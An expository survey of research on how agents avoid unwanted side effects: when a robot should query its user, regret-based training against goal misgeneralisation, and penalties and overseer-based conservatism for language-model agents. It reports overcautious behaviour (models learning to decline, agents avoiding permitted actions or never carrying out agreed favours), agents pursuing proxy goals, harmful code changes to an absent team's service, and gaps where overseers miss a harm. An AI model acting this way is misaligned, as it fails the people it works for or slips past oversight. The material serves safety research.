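In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) study a robot that may interrupt its user once, with a question about at most k features. In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest path crosses a clean carpet. Other paths go through a door and past some boxes, which may hold fragile things.

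The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into free, locked and unknown. It knows that it may change the free features, such as its own location, and that it must never change the locked ones. It doesn't know whether the user would mind a change to the unknown ones. The user considers every feature either free or locked. A free feature has a penalty weight of 0 and a locked one has an unlimited weight, so the user cannot say that dirtying the carpet is acceptable if it saves ten minutes.

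Until the user says otherwise, the robot treats unknown features as locked. It finds the best policy under this restriction with the linear program over visitation frequencies from the previous section, adding the constraint that f(s, a) = 0 for every action in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. Maximin produces the same ban when nothing limits the penalties, and Zhang and colleagues adopt it as a safety assumption. The robot uses minimax regret only to choose which question to ask, not to decide whether it may change an unknown feature.

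The robot next works out which features are worth asking about. For any combination of locked features there is a best policy, which Zhang and colleagues call a dominating policy. A feature is relevant if some dominating policy changes it. The robot finds these policies step by step:

1. With no unknown feature locked, the best path crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. With the carpet locked, the best path moves the first box and opens the second door, so both become relevant.
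3. With the carpet and the first box locked, the best path moves the second box and opens the same door.
4. With the carpet and both boxes locked, the robot walks around the boxes and opens the door.

The robot continues until it has covered every combination of the relevant features it has found, but it can skip many of them, including 11 of the 16 in this example. For instance, the first path changes only the carpet, so locking a box makes no difference while the carpet is free. The robot also never needs to ask about a third box and a third door, because no answer about them would change its path. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the same point for agents that average: a question has no positive information value if its answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of its actions.

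### The regret of a question

A question has regret if a different question of the same size would have led to a better policy. To find the largest regret of a question Q, an imaginary adversary picks a rival policy p that changes at most k unknown features. It makes exactly those features free and locks the rest. The robot learns only about the features in Q, so it can change only those that Q and p have in common:

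largest regret of Q = max over p of [V(p) − V(best policy that changes only unknown features in both Q and p)].

The following layout has the same costs and regrets as an example from Zhang and colleagues' slides. The robot may ask about two of three carpets, A, B and C.

| Route | Carpets it dirties | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Over A and B | A and B | 0 |
| Over A, around B | A | 1 |
| Over C | C | 10 |
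| Around all carpets | None | 20 |

A greedy robot looks at the best route and asks about A and B. If both are locked and C is free, it has to take the last route at a cost of 20, when asking about C would have let it take a route with a cost of 10, so the largest regret is 10. If the robot instead asks about A and C, the worst case is that A and B are both free. It then goes around B at a cost of 1 instead of 0, so the largest regret is 1. Under minimax regret, the robot therefore asks about A and C. It doesn't ask about B, although B is on the best route, because going through B saves only 1.

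With many features, checking every possible question takes too long, so Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems that shorten the search. The first is that the best k-feature question from a subset of the features is the best overall if, for every such question, the adversary's policy changes only features in that subset. The search can therefore start with the features in one question, add any others that the adversary's policy changes, and repeat until no new ones appear.

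The second theorem rules out questions that cannot be better than one the robot has already checked. If the robot asks about A and B, the adversary responds with the route over C. The adversary can respond the same way to any other question that omits C, so the largest regret for that question is at least 10. If there were a fourth carpet, D, the robot could skip the questions about A and D and about B and D.

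How much this saves depends on the layout. Zhang and colleagues describe one with a long row of carpets where the search needs only the first three, and another where it has to check every pair.

### How well the questions worked

The test took place on a 6 by 6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets, each an unknown feature. The robot started in one corner and had to reach a switch in the opposite one. Cells with carpet cost nothing to enter, while the others had a random cost between 0 and 1. Two edges of the grid never had carpets, so the robot always had at least one safe path. It asked one question before moving. Across 1,500 trials, Zhang and colleagues compared their search with five rivals:

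| Method | How it chooses the k features |
|---|---|
| Brute force | Checks every question about relevant features |
| Chain of adversaries | Adds features greedily in response to the adversary |
| Random, relevant | Picks relevant features at random |
| Random, unknown | Picks unknown features at random |
| No question | Keeps the initial safe policy |

They scored each question from 0, for the lowest possible maximum regret, to 1, for a question that tells the robot nothing. Their search always matched brute force and was much faster as k grew. The greedy chain was often as good for small k. When k was close to the number of unknown features, every method that asked questions did well. The gap between their search and the others was largest when the robot could ask about 4 features and all 10 were relevant.

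No other method could score better than the search, because the score measures the quantity that the search minimises. Zhang and colleagues also measured average regret when each feature had a probability p of being free. Questions rarely helped when p was very low, and the greedy chain did as well as the search when p was near 1, but the search did better in between.

Because the ban is separate from the choice of question, a poor question can waste the user's time but cannot lead the robot to change anything without permission. A designer can therefore use rough approximations to choose the question, as long as the robot still plans its actual route with the ban in place.

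Zhang and colleagues also sketch a version in which the user may allow a door to be open temporarily, as long as the robot closes it by the end. The greedy chain selected two questions about the same door, since the user might let the robot leave it open. The minimax-regret search selected questions about the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step and crossing the carpet might save more.

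### When the robot has no safe plan

The 2018 method needs a safe policy to start from, because it measures how much a question improves on that policy. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot whose every path to the switch changes something it might not be allowed to change. The robot must reach its goal, so staying put doesn't count as a safe policy. It asks about one feature at a time until it finds a permitted path or proves that none exists, trying to ask as few questions as possible on average.

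This objective doesn't use regret. The robot assigns each feature a prior probability of being free, and that probability is hard to justify for a novel feature. But a bad prior does less harm here than in choosing a route, because it only leads to extra questions.

In their example, the upper path changes features 1 and 2, and the lower path changes 1 and 3. Suppose feature 1 is free with probability 0.5 and the other two with probability 0.6 each. A simple approach is to pick the path most likely to be safe and ask first about the feature on it that is most likely to be free, which is 2 or 3. This takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7, because if feature 1 is locked, both paths are ruled out and the robot can stop asking.

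To find such questions in larger problems, Zhang and colleagues use two collections of sets. The first lists the features that each path changes, here {1, 2} and {1, 3}. If every set in this collection contains a locked feature, no safe path exists. The second lists the smallest combinations of features that would block every path if locked, here {1} and {2, 3}. If every set in this collection contains a free feature, a safe path exists. Their first method scores a question by the share of each collection that its answer is expected to settle. Feature 1 has a 0.5 probability of being free, which would settle half of the second collection, and a 0.5 probability of being locked, which would settle all of the first. Its score is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for either of the other features.

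The second method also estimates how likely a safe path is. If feature 1 is free with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.1, the first method still starts with feature 1 and needs 2.71 questions on average. Because both paths are probably closed, the second method tries to prove that they are by asking about features 2 and 3, which takes 2.09 questions on average.

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on 6 by 6 grids with five random walls and between 10 and 14 carpets. Both methods asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy, which needed about 41 seconds of computation per question with 14 carpets. The second method came slightly closer but needed a little more computation than the first. Simpler methods did about as well only when most carpets were probably free or most were probably locked. The pattern was similar on a 10 by 10 grid with 40 carpets.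 They could not compute the best strategy for that grid, so they compared the methods with an imaginary robot that already knew the answers.

### Features that keep arriving

A robot that works for years will meet new features after it has finished asking about the old ones. To handle this, Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, adds questions to inverse reward design. The robot collects the environments it meets into batches. For each batch, it selects a few candidate reward functions whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most, and asks a person which of them leads to the best behaviour in each environment. It updates its probability distribution over reward functions after every answer and carries the result over to the next batch.

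One experiment on 12 by 12 grids used six batches of five environments, with two questions per batch. Each batch introduced features that had been zero in all earlier batches. The robot needed about 40 updates to reach optimal performance, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. Each update requires a separate answer, because the person answers every question once per environment.

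Between answers, the robot plans cautiously. Liampas compared four ways of scoring a cell: the worst reward across 10 sampled sets of weights, the worst across 100, and the average reward minus the variance of the sampled rewards, with the variance multiplied by 1 or by 100. Multiplying the variance by 1 gave the best combination of low regret and low uncertainty, and the robot reached the optimal policy soonest. In a comparison on one map, the robot stayed close to its starting point when it used the worst reward across 100 samples or multiplied the variance by 100. Liampas calls this tendency to ignore the goal "blindness to success".

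Unlike maximin, a variance penalty can make the robot reject an action that is better in every case. Suppose the ground's weight is equally likely to be 0 or −20, so crossing is worth either 10 or 30. Crossing is better than staying put in both cases, so the robot crosses under maximin. But the average is 20 and the variance is 100, so subtracting the variance gives crossing a score of −80, and the robot stays put. The right multiple of the variance to subtract also depends on the unit of value, because multiplying all values by ten would multiply the variance by a hundred. A multiple of 1 worked in these grids, but that is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

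### Wrong answers and missing answers

Minimax regret favours asking with unlimited penalties only if the answer is certain to be right. Suppose the owner is wrong 1% of the time about whether w is below 10. If the weight is W, the robot crosses by mistake in 1% of cases, and the expected regret of asking is

1 + 0.01 × (W − 10).

This is below 10, the largest regret of staying put, only if W is below 910. If the owner is wrong 10% of the time, W has to be below 100. If nothing limits W, even a one-in-a-billion chance of a wrong answer makes the expected regret of asking infinite, and the robot stays put without asking. Asking therefore removes the need for a bound on W only if the user is never wrong.

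The robot could ask twice and cross only if the user says both times that doing so is harmless. If the errors were independent, this would raise the limit on W from 910 to about 90,000. But a user who has forgotten sowing the seedbed will give the same wrong answer the second time, so the robot would do better to ask another person.

*CAPTURE* (2026) derives a simpler condition for personalised language-model agents that decide whether to accept or reject a piece of information. The agent should ask if its chance of a mistake without asking is greater than the burden of asking, measured as a fraction of a mistake, plus the chance of a wrong answer. An agent with a 20% chance of a mistake should therefore ask if the burden equals 5% of a mistake and the user is wrong 10% of the time. The rule needs no bound on harm because it counts every mistake as equally bad, an assumption that does not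 suit a robot that may destroy something valuable.

The owner may also not know. If the robot gets no useful answer and stays put, its regret is 11 if the ground was harmless, which is more than if it had stayed put without asking. A robot that considers "I don't know" possible but doesn't assign it a probability would therefore never ask when W is unlimited. If the robot can assume that the owner knows the answer with probability a, its largest expected regret is 1 + 10 × (1 − a), so asking is worthwhile if a is above 10%.

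Even an owner who recognises the ground may find the robot's question hard to answer, because they would have to judge candidate reward functions from lists of weights. Liampas's simulated user did not face this problem because it already knew the true reward. Liampas suggests showing people the routes that each function produces. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* also expresses doubt about how well an agent can learn from human oversight to avoid side effects.

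A more basic problem is that the robot can only ask about features it represents. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that an agent's description of the world may include only what matters for its task. If the robot records its own position and the parcel's but nothing about the ground, it has no unknown feature to ask about. Zhang and colleagues' methods assume that somebody has already supplied a list of features that the user understands.

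### How many questions people will answer

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people how the American system for allocating donor hearts should balance six goals, such as survival on the waiting list and the distance a heart has to travel. Participants compared pairs of overall outcomes. The 26 who finished needed an average of 39.8 questions, with a range of 17 to 74. Those who gave up stopped after an average of 8.3.

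The answers were also far from perfectly consistent. Each participant then answered ten more questions, and the preferences the program had learned matched 75.8% of these answers, or 80% excluding the cases that participants called too close to decide. Some mismatches may come from the assumption that value is linear in the goals, but three language models that were also given the participants' written explanations predicted no better.

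Regan and Boutilier's simulated users, by contrast, answered up to 200 questions without an error. The users of a robot that asks about a novel feature every few minutes would probably be as impatient as the people who left after eight questions.

Zilberstein and colleagues considered minimax regret but decided against it as their main method because they wanted to learn preferences they could reuse as the available policies changed. Regret can be used to determine when a program has enough information to choose from a fixed set of options, but a guarantee of low regret for one set does not generally hold for another. For example, if the robot's owner says only that w is below 10, the robot can cross with no regret when the alternative is staying put. If the detour opens the next day, the largest regret is 6 for crossing and 4 for the detour, and the robot has to ask again.

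They show that regret can recover the weights themselves if the program measures it over every conceivable combination of outcomes. For weights scaled to length one, the largest regret is then half the squared distance between the estimate and the farthest weights that still fit the answers. In simulations with six goals, this version needed more questions than their method, which first removes weights that don't fit the answers and then eliminates candidate outcomes. Another method needed about as few questions as theirs but lost the most accuracy when answers were noisy.

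Their study doesn't cover novel features in the sense used here. The researchers chose the six goals with clinicians, knew which direction was better for each, and scaled the weights so that none could exceed one. For a robot with one delivery to make, the narrower answer that minimax regret requires is also easier to get.

Other recent work accounts for the burden that questions place on a user's attention. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that asks only if the value of asking, minus the burden, exceeds the value of acting at once. In one test, the burden was zero for messages of up to 100 words from the assistant or 50 from the user, then rose to 1 as the message grew to twice that length. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person. An agent that searches for the answer itself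 leaves the person free to help with another task, but each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. An agent can also carry on with other work while it waits for a reply.

Sometimes it is more useful for the person to change the surroundings than to answer a question. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) notes that human feedback is often hard to obtain and lets the person make small changes to the environment instead. If the owner lays boards over the unknown ground, the robot can cross without learning the penalty for damaging it.

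## The two rules as training objectives for neural networks

A designer can also use either rule to train a neural network. In reinforcement learning, a program runs the network many times, scores its behavior and adjusts the network to raise the score. To apply maximin or minimax regret, the program concentrates on the case where the network currently does worst by that rule.

In most of this work, the uncertainty set contains the environments in which the agent might have to act, rather than possible weights for one novel effect, and the designer knows the right reward in each environment. For language models, the set may contain several reward models, networks that predict how people would rate an answer. Results about environments only partly apply to the robot, because an agent can often observe which environment it is in, while the robot can't observe w.

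### An adversary that designs environments

Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching cheese in a maze. A second program, the adversary, chooses the mazes in which the mouse trains. Under maximin, the adversary looks for mazes where the mouse's return, its total reward, is lowest. Under minimax regret, it looks for mazes where the mouse's return is furthest below the best possible return in that maze.

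| Maze | Best possible return | Mouse's average return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises return picks the third maze, where the mouse learns nothing because every behaviour earns 0. An adversary that maximises regret picks the hard maze, where the mouse can improve. This adversary gains nothing by making a maze impossible, because the best possible return is then also 0, so the regret is 0.

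*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) credits the regret-maximising adversary to Dennis and colleagues, who proposed it in 2020 as a form of "unsupervised environment design". Its supporters hoped that agents would learn faster and cope better with unfamiliar environments. Dennis and colleagues also argued that maximin fails when some environments allow a higher return than others, because the agent has no incentive to exceed, in any environment, the best return it could get in the worst one. If one maze is impossible to solve, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so a skilled mouse scores no better under maximin than one that never moves.

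Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of adversary. For most training mixes, about 80% of the mazes stored by the adversary that minimised return were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. Mice trained with this adversary did not become competent even in ordinary mazes.

### Learning the wrong goal

Suppose the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. A mouse that runs to the corner gets almost as much reward as one that looks for the cheese, but it fails once the cheese is elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy goal that resembled the true goal in training.

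Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level, such as a particular maze, distinguishing if some behaviour that is ideal for the proxy goal falls more than an amount C short of the best return for the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. In the remaining levels, any behaviour that is ideal for the proxy goal is ideal for the true goal too. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and training stops within ε of the optimum, then:

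1. When training maximises average return and α is at most ε, it can produce a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment and falls more than βC short of the best average return there.
2. When training minimises the largest expected regret, the average return after deployment is always within ε of the best.

For example, let α and ε be 0.01, C be 0.9 and β be 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training but more than 0.9 after deployment. The first theorem shows only that ordinary training can produce such a mouse. The second theorem rules it out, because an adversary could find mazes where the mouse's regret exceeds 0.9.

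The proof of the second theorem relies on the mouse seeing the whole maze. One policy can then act optimally in every maze, so the lowest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum has expected regret of at most ε on any mix of mazes, including the mix in deployment.

This does not hold for the robot, because it can't see the weight and no single policy is best for every value of it. With w between 0 and 15 and no detour, the best random choice between crossing and staying put still had a maximum expected regret of 10/3. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also give a bound for agents that see only part of their environment, and this bound allows for the regret that no policy can avoid.

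The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct in every level. An adversary could add lava to Alice's training maps, but if her written reward gives lava no weight, crossing it incurs no regret. Training on those maps would teach the robot to treat lava as harmless. Regret-based training can therefore help with a feature that is rare in training but that the designer has valued correctly, though it can't supply the value of a novel feature.

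### How rare the distinguishing levels could be

The experiments used three tasks in small mazes. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed before the mouse learned the true goal.

| Task | Usual training level | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | 1% |
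| Open chests with keys | 3 keys and 10 chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Ordinary training drew levels at random from fixed mixes. The share of distinguishing levels in these mixes ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested each policy on 256 distinguishing levels. When a policy failed, the mouse usually still reached the corner or the dish, so it could find its way but had learned the wrong goal.

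They compared this with two regret-based methods. The simpler one stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also randomly edits stored levels, for example by adding a wall, to find similar levels with high regret. Each method used one of two estimates of regret. The practical estimate subtracts the policy's latest average return from the highest return seen so far in that level. The exact one uses an algorithm that solves the level, which is possible only for simple tasks like these.

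In the task where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based version learned the true goal when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the total, and some did so at lower shares. Ordinary training failed at 1%. ACCEL with exact regret remained robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. The adversary had found the rare distinguishing levels and raised their share of the training.

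Longer ordinary training helped only a little. On the dish task, it eventually overcame the failure at a share of 0.1%. At lower shares, ordinary training for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than most regret-based versions did after 200 million. Regret-based runs took roughly twice as long for the same number of training steps because they also involved trying out candidate levels.

The regret-based methods still failed when the training mix contained no distinguishing levels and the edits couldn't create any, because the adversary had none to find. ACCEL succeeded without such levels in the mix when Abdel Sadek and colleagues let its edits move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests. Some policies also had blind spots, particular positions where the mouse missed the cheese.

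In the task with keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. Suppose a level has three chests, each worth 1, but the mouse has never opened more than one there. If it now opens one every time, the practical estimate of regret is 0, although the true regret is 2. The adversary therefore drops a level the mouse would have learned from. Similarly, the robot would underestimate the regret of crossing if its planner had never found the detour.

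### Taking the worst of several reward models

When training a language model, disagreement between reward models can take the place of an unknown weight. A designer can train several reward models on people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to raise whichever score is lowest. This is maximin with a short list of reward functions as the uncertainty set. It discourages answers that score well under only one reward model.

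It may also encourage refusal, depending on what the designer subtracts. Suppose two reward models, A and B, score four replies to a question. The last column shows each reply's score minus that of the usual answer, the reference, under whichever model makes this difference lower.

| Reply | Model A | Model B | Lowest score | Smallest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
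| Usual answer | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Usual answer with an error corrected | 7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar answer | 12 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If the designer subtracts nothing, the language model learns to decline, because reward models A and B score every real answer differently. If the designer subtracts the score of the usual answer, the language model learns to give the corrected one, because both reward models score it higher than the usual answer, even though they differ on how good the usual answer is. The language model doesn't learn to give the unfamiliar answer in either case.

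Subtraction therefore makes the language model cautious about departing from the reference policy instead of about uncertain answers. If the reference policy declines, every real answer has a negative smallest lead, so the language model declines too. If the reference policy gives the unfamiliar answer, every other reply scores at least 5 lower under model A, so the language model keeps giving that answer.

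As in the earlier methods that learn from comparisons, subtraction also cancels the arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores. If model B added 100 to all its scores, model A would always give the lowest score, and without subtraction the language model would learn to give the unfamiliar answer. Subtraction does not cancel differences in scale, so a model whose scores are ten times as large has ten times as much influence on the comparison of leads.

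The program can take the lowest score for each answer, or average each model's scores over many answers and take the lowest average. The first method is more cautious, just as the robot was more cautious when it took a new worst case at each step.

Neither method helps if every reward model makes the same mistake. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may all overrate an answer that has a feature missing from those comparisons. Even the lowest score is then too high, and the models' agreement makes it look reliable.

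### A penalty without a reward for the task

Under maximin, the robot behaves as if its designer had set the penalty to W. Experiments with ordinary fixed penalties therefore give some evidence of how maximin might work in training, although the designers in those experiments already know which actions to penalise.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trains language-model agents by scoring a group of attempts at the same task and reinforcing those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails and only success earns a reward, all the scores are equal and the agent learns nothing.

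A penalty breaks the tie between failed attempts, but it can favour inaction. Suppose four failed attempts at a proof contain 3, 2, 1 and 0 errors, and each error subtracts 1 from the score. The average score is −1.5, so the program most strongly reinforces the attempt without errors, even if it has none only because the agent barely tried.

To see how far this goes, Li and Shi trained a language model with 30 billion parameters to prove theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. They tried five ways of scoring the attempts and ran each three times:

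| What the score included | Result |
|---|---|
| Credit for any valid step | Kept proving theorems in all three runs |
| Credit for progress towards the proof | Kept proving theorems in all three runs |
| Credit for progress only if the proof eventually succeeded | Kept proving theorems in all three runs, most consistently |
| Credit and a penalty for errors | Collapsed in two runs, full success in one |
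| Only a penalty for errors | Success fell to about zero in all three runs |

The formula U = V − w × effect predicts the last row. If V is 0 for every plan and w is positive, no plan can score above 0, and doing nothing scores 0. Raising or lowering the penalty would not help, because the score doesn't reward any action.

Penalties worked better when the agent also earned a reward for finishing the task. In a test with real computer commands, Li and Shi penalised a smaller language model for destructive actions such as deleting files. Over five runs, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The success rate was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The agent also took about 13 productive actions per attempt instead of 4, so it had not become passive. Because success rates were low, the test does not show whether the penalty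 would reduce the success of a more capable agent.

A penalty for the wrong thing can still cause inaction. In simulated customer service for an airline, general rules such as confirming before a risky action had little to do with solving the customer's problem, and the agent soon learned to avoid risky actions. Rules based on the airline's own procedures prevented this, but on average the agent did no better with them than with a reward for success alone.

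These results come from a preprint by a university researcher and a company that builds such agents. According to its acknowledgements, an AI coding agent planned and ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' direction. Li and Shi report that one promising result elsewhere in the project reversed when they repeated the run, and they ask readers to rely on the pattern in the proof experiment rather than the exact success rates. The collapse under a pure penalty is the most credible part of that pattern, since it occurred in every run and has a simple explanation.

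### Penalising harm to absent teams

An agent may not know who depends on the thing it is changing. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this with two language-model agents that share a code repository. One agent needs a change to a file that the other owns. A reviewer would normally have to approve the change, but the reviewer is unavailable, so the owner may make it as a favour. In the tasks used here, the obvious change breaks a service belonging to an absent team, but a safe alternative always exists.

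This experiment did not train the agents. It told them that harming the absent team would lower their score and gave them repeated feedback about harm. In two other conditions, agents received only feedback after a failure, which either listed the recently edited files or identified the change that caused it. Each condition had 20 sequences of 10 tasks. The counts below follow from the percentages that Choudhury and colleagues report:

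| Condition | Harmful favours | Safe favours | Tasks where the requester succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68 | 87 | 77.5% |
| Penalty for harm | 34 | 107 | 70.5% |
| Feedback listing edited files | 42 | 123 | 83.0% |
| Feedback identifying the cause | 36 | 138 | 83.5% |

The penalty cut the share of favours that were harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it reduced the share of tasks with any favour from 77.5% to 70.5%. The number of safe favours rose, so many owners switched to a safer change instead of refusing. Others became too cautious. In one task, an owner without the penalty added a setting that affected only the requester's service, but with the penalty the owner endorsed the same safe proposal and never carried it out.

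Feedback that identified the cause prevented nearly as many harmful favours as the penalty and led to 31 more safe ones. Like an answer to the robot's question, it gave the agent information about which changes mattered, so the agent had less reason to avoid all of them. The evidence comes from only one language model, and the difference in requester success between the penalty and no intervention was 14 tasks out of 200.

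### Adjusting the penalty after each loss

If a designer can't tell how strong a penalty should be, a program can adjust it while the agent is working. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this without retraining the agent. In each situation there is a baseline action, such as doing nothing, that they assume to be harmless. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models, score every available action. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

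U(action) − λ × Δ(action),

where U is the agent's own score, Δ is the total amount by which the overseers' scores differ from their scores for the baseline, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If λ is high enough, the agent always chooses the baseline. An action scores worse than the baseline once λ exceeds the action's advantage in U divided by Δ. The same ratio of extra value to extra disturbance determined when the maximin robot would leave its effect-free plan. With finitely many situations and actions, one of these ratios is the largest, and any λ above it is high enough.

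The proof requires Δ to be positive for every action other than the baseline. If no overseer notices the unknown ground, Δ may be 0 for crossing it, and then no value of λ will stop the robot. Since Δ counts changes in either direction, it also penalises actions that the overseers think are better than the baseline.

After each action, the program observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the penalty:

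new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target).

Suppose the step size η is 0.1 and the target is an average loss of 0.05. A loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one violation, which matches the target of 1 in 20. If L is the value of λ above which the agent always chooses the baseline, and λ starts at or below L + η, Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over n actions is at most

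target + [(L − starting λ)/η + 1] / n.

The guarantee needs no probabilities and holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It can be weak at first. If L is 0.8 and λ starts at 0, the extra term after 100 actions is 0.09, nearly twice a target of 0.05.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which a player can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. A stronger language model played, and five copies of a weaker one acted as overseers. The baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations. The results for one game, averaged over 10 runs of 100 steps, were:

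| Method | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the agent committed far fewer violations than without a penalty and earned about the same reward. With a target of 5%, it gave up most of its possible gain over the baseline. The stronger model also judged which actions were violations, so the percentages depend on its judgment.

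For the robot, this method replaces the bound W with a target rate of harm, which a designer may find easier to state. But the program needs feedback after each action on whether the action caused a loss, and the robot can't get that without the owner. Overman and Bayati suggest that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls an average over many actions. The penalty rises only after the first loss, which is too late if the robot has destroyed something irreplaceable.
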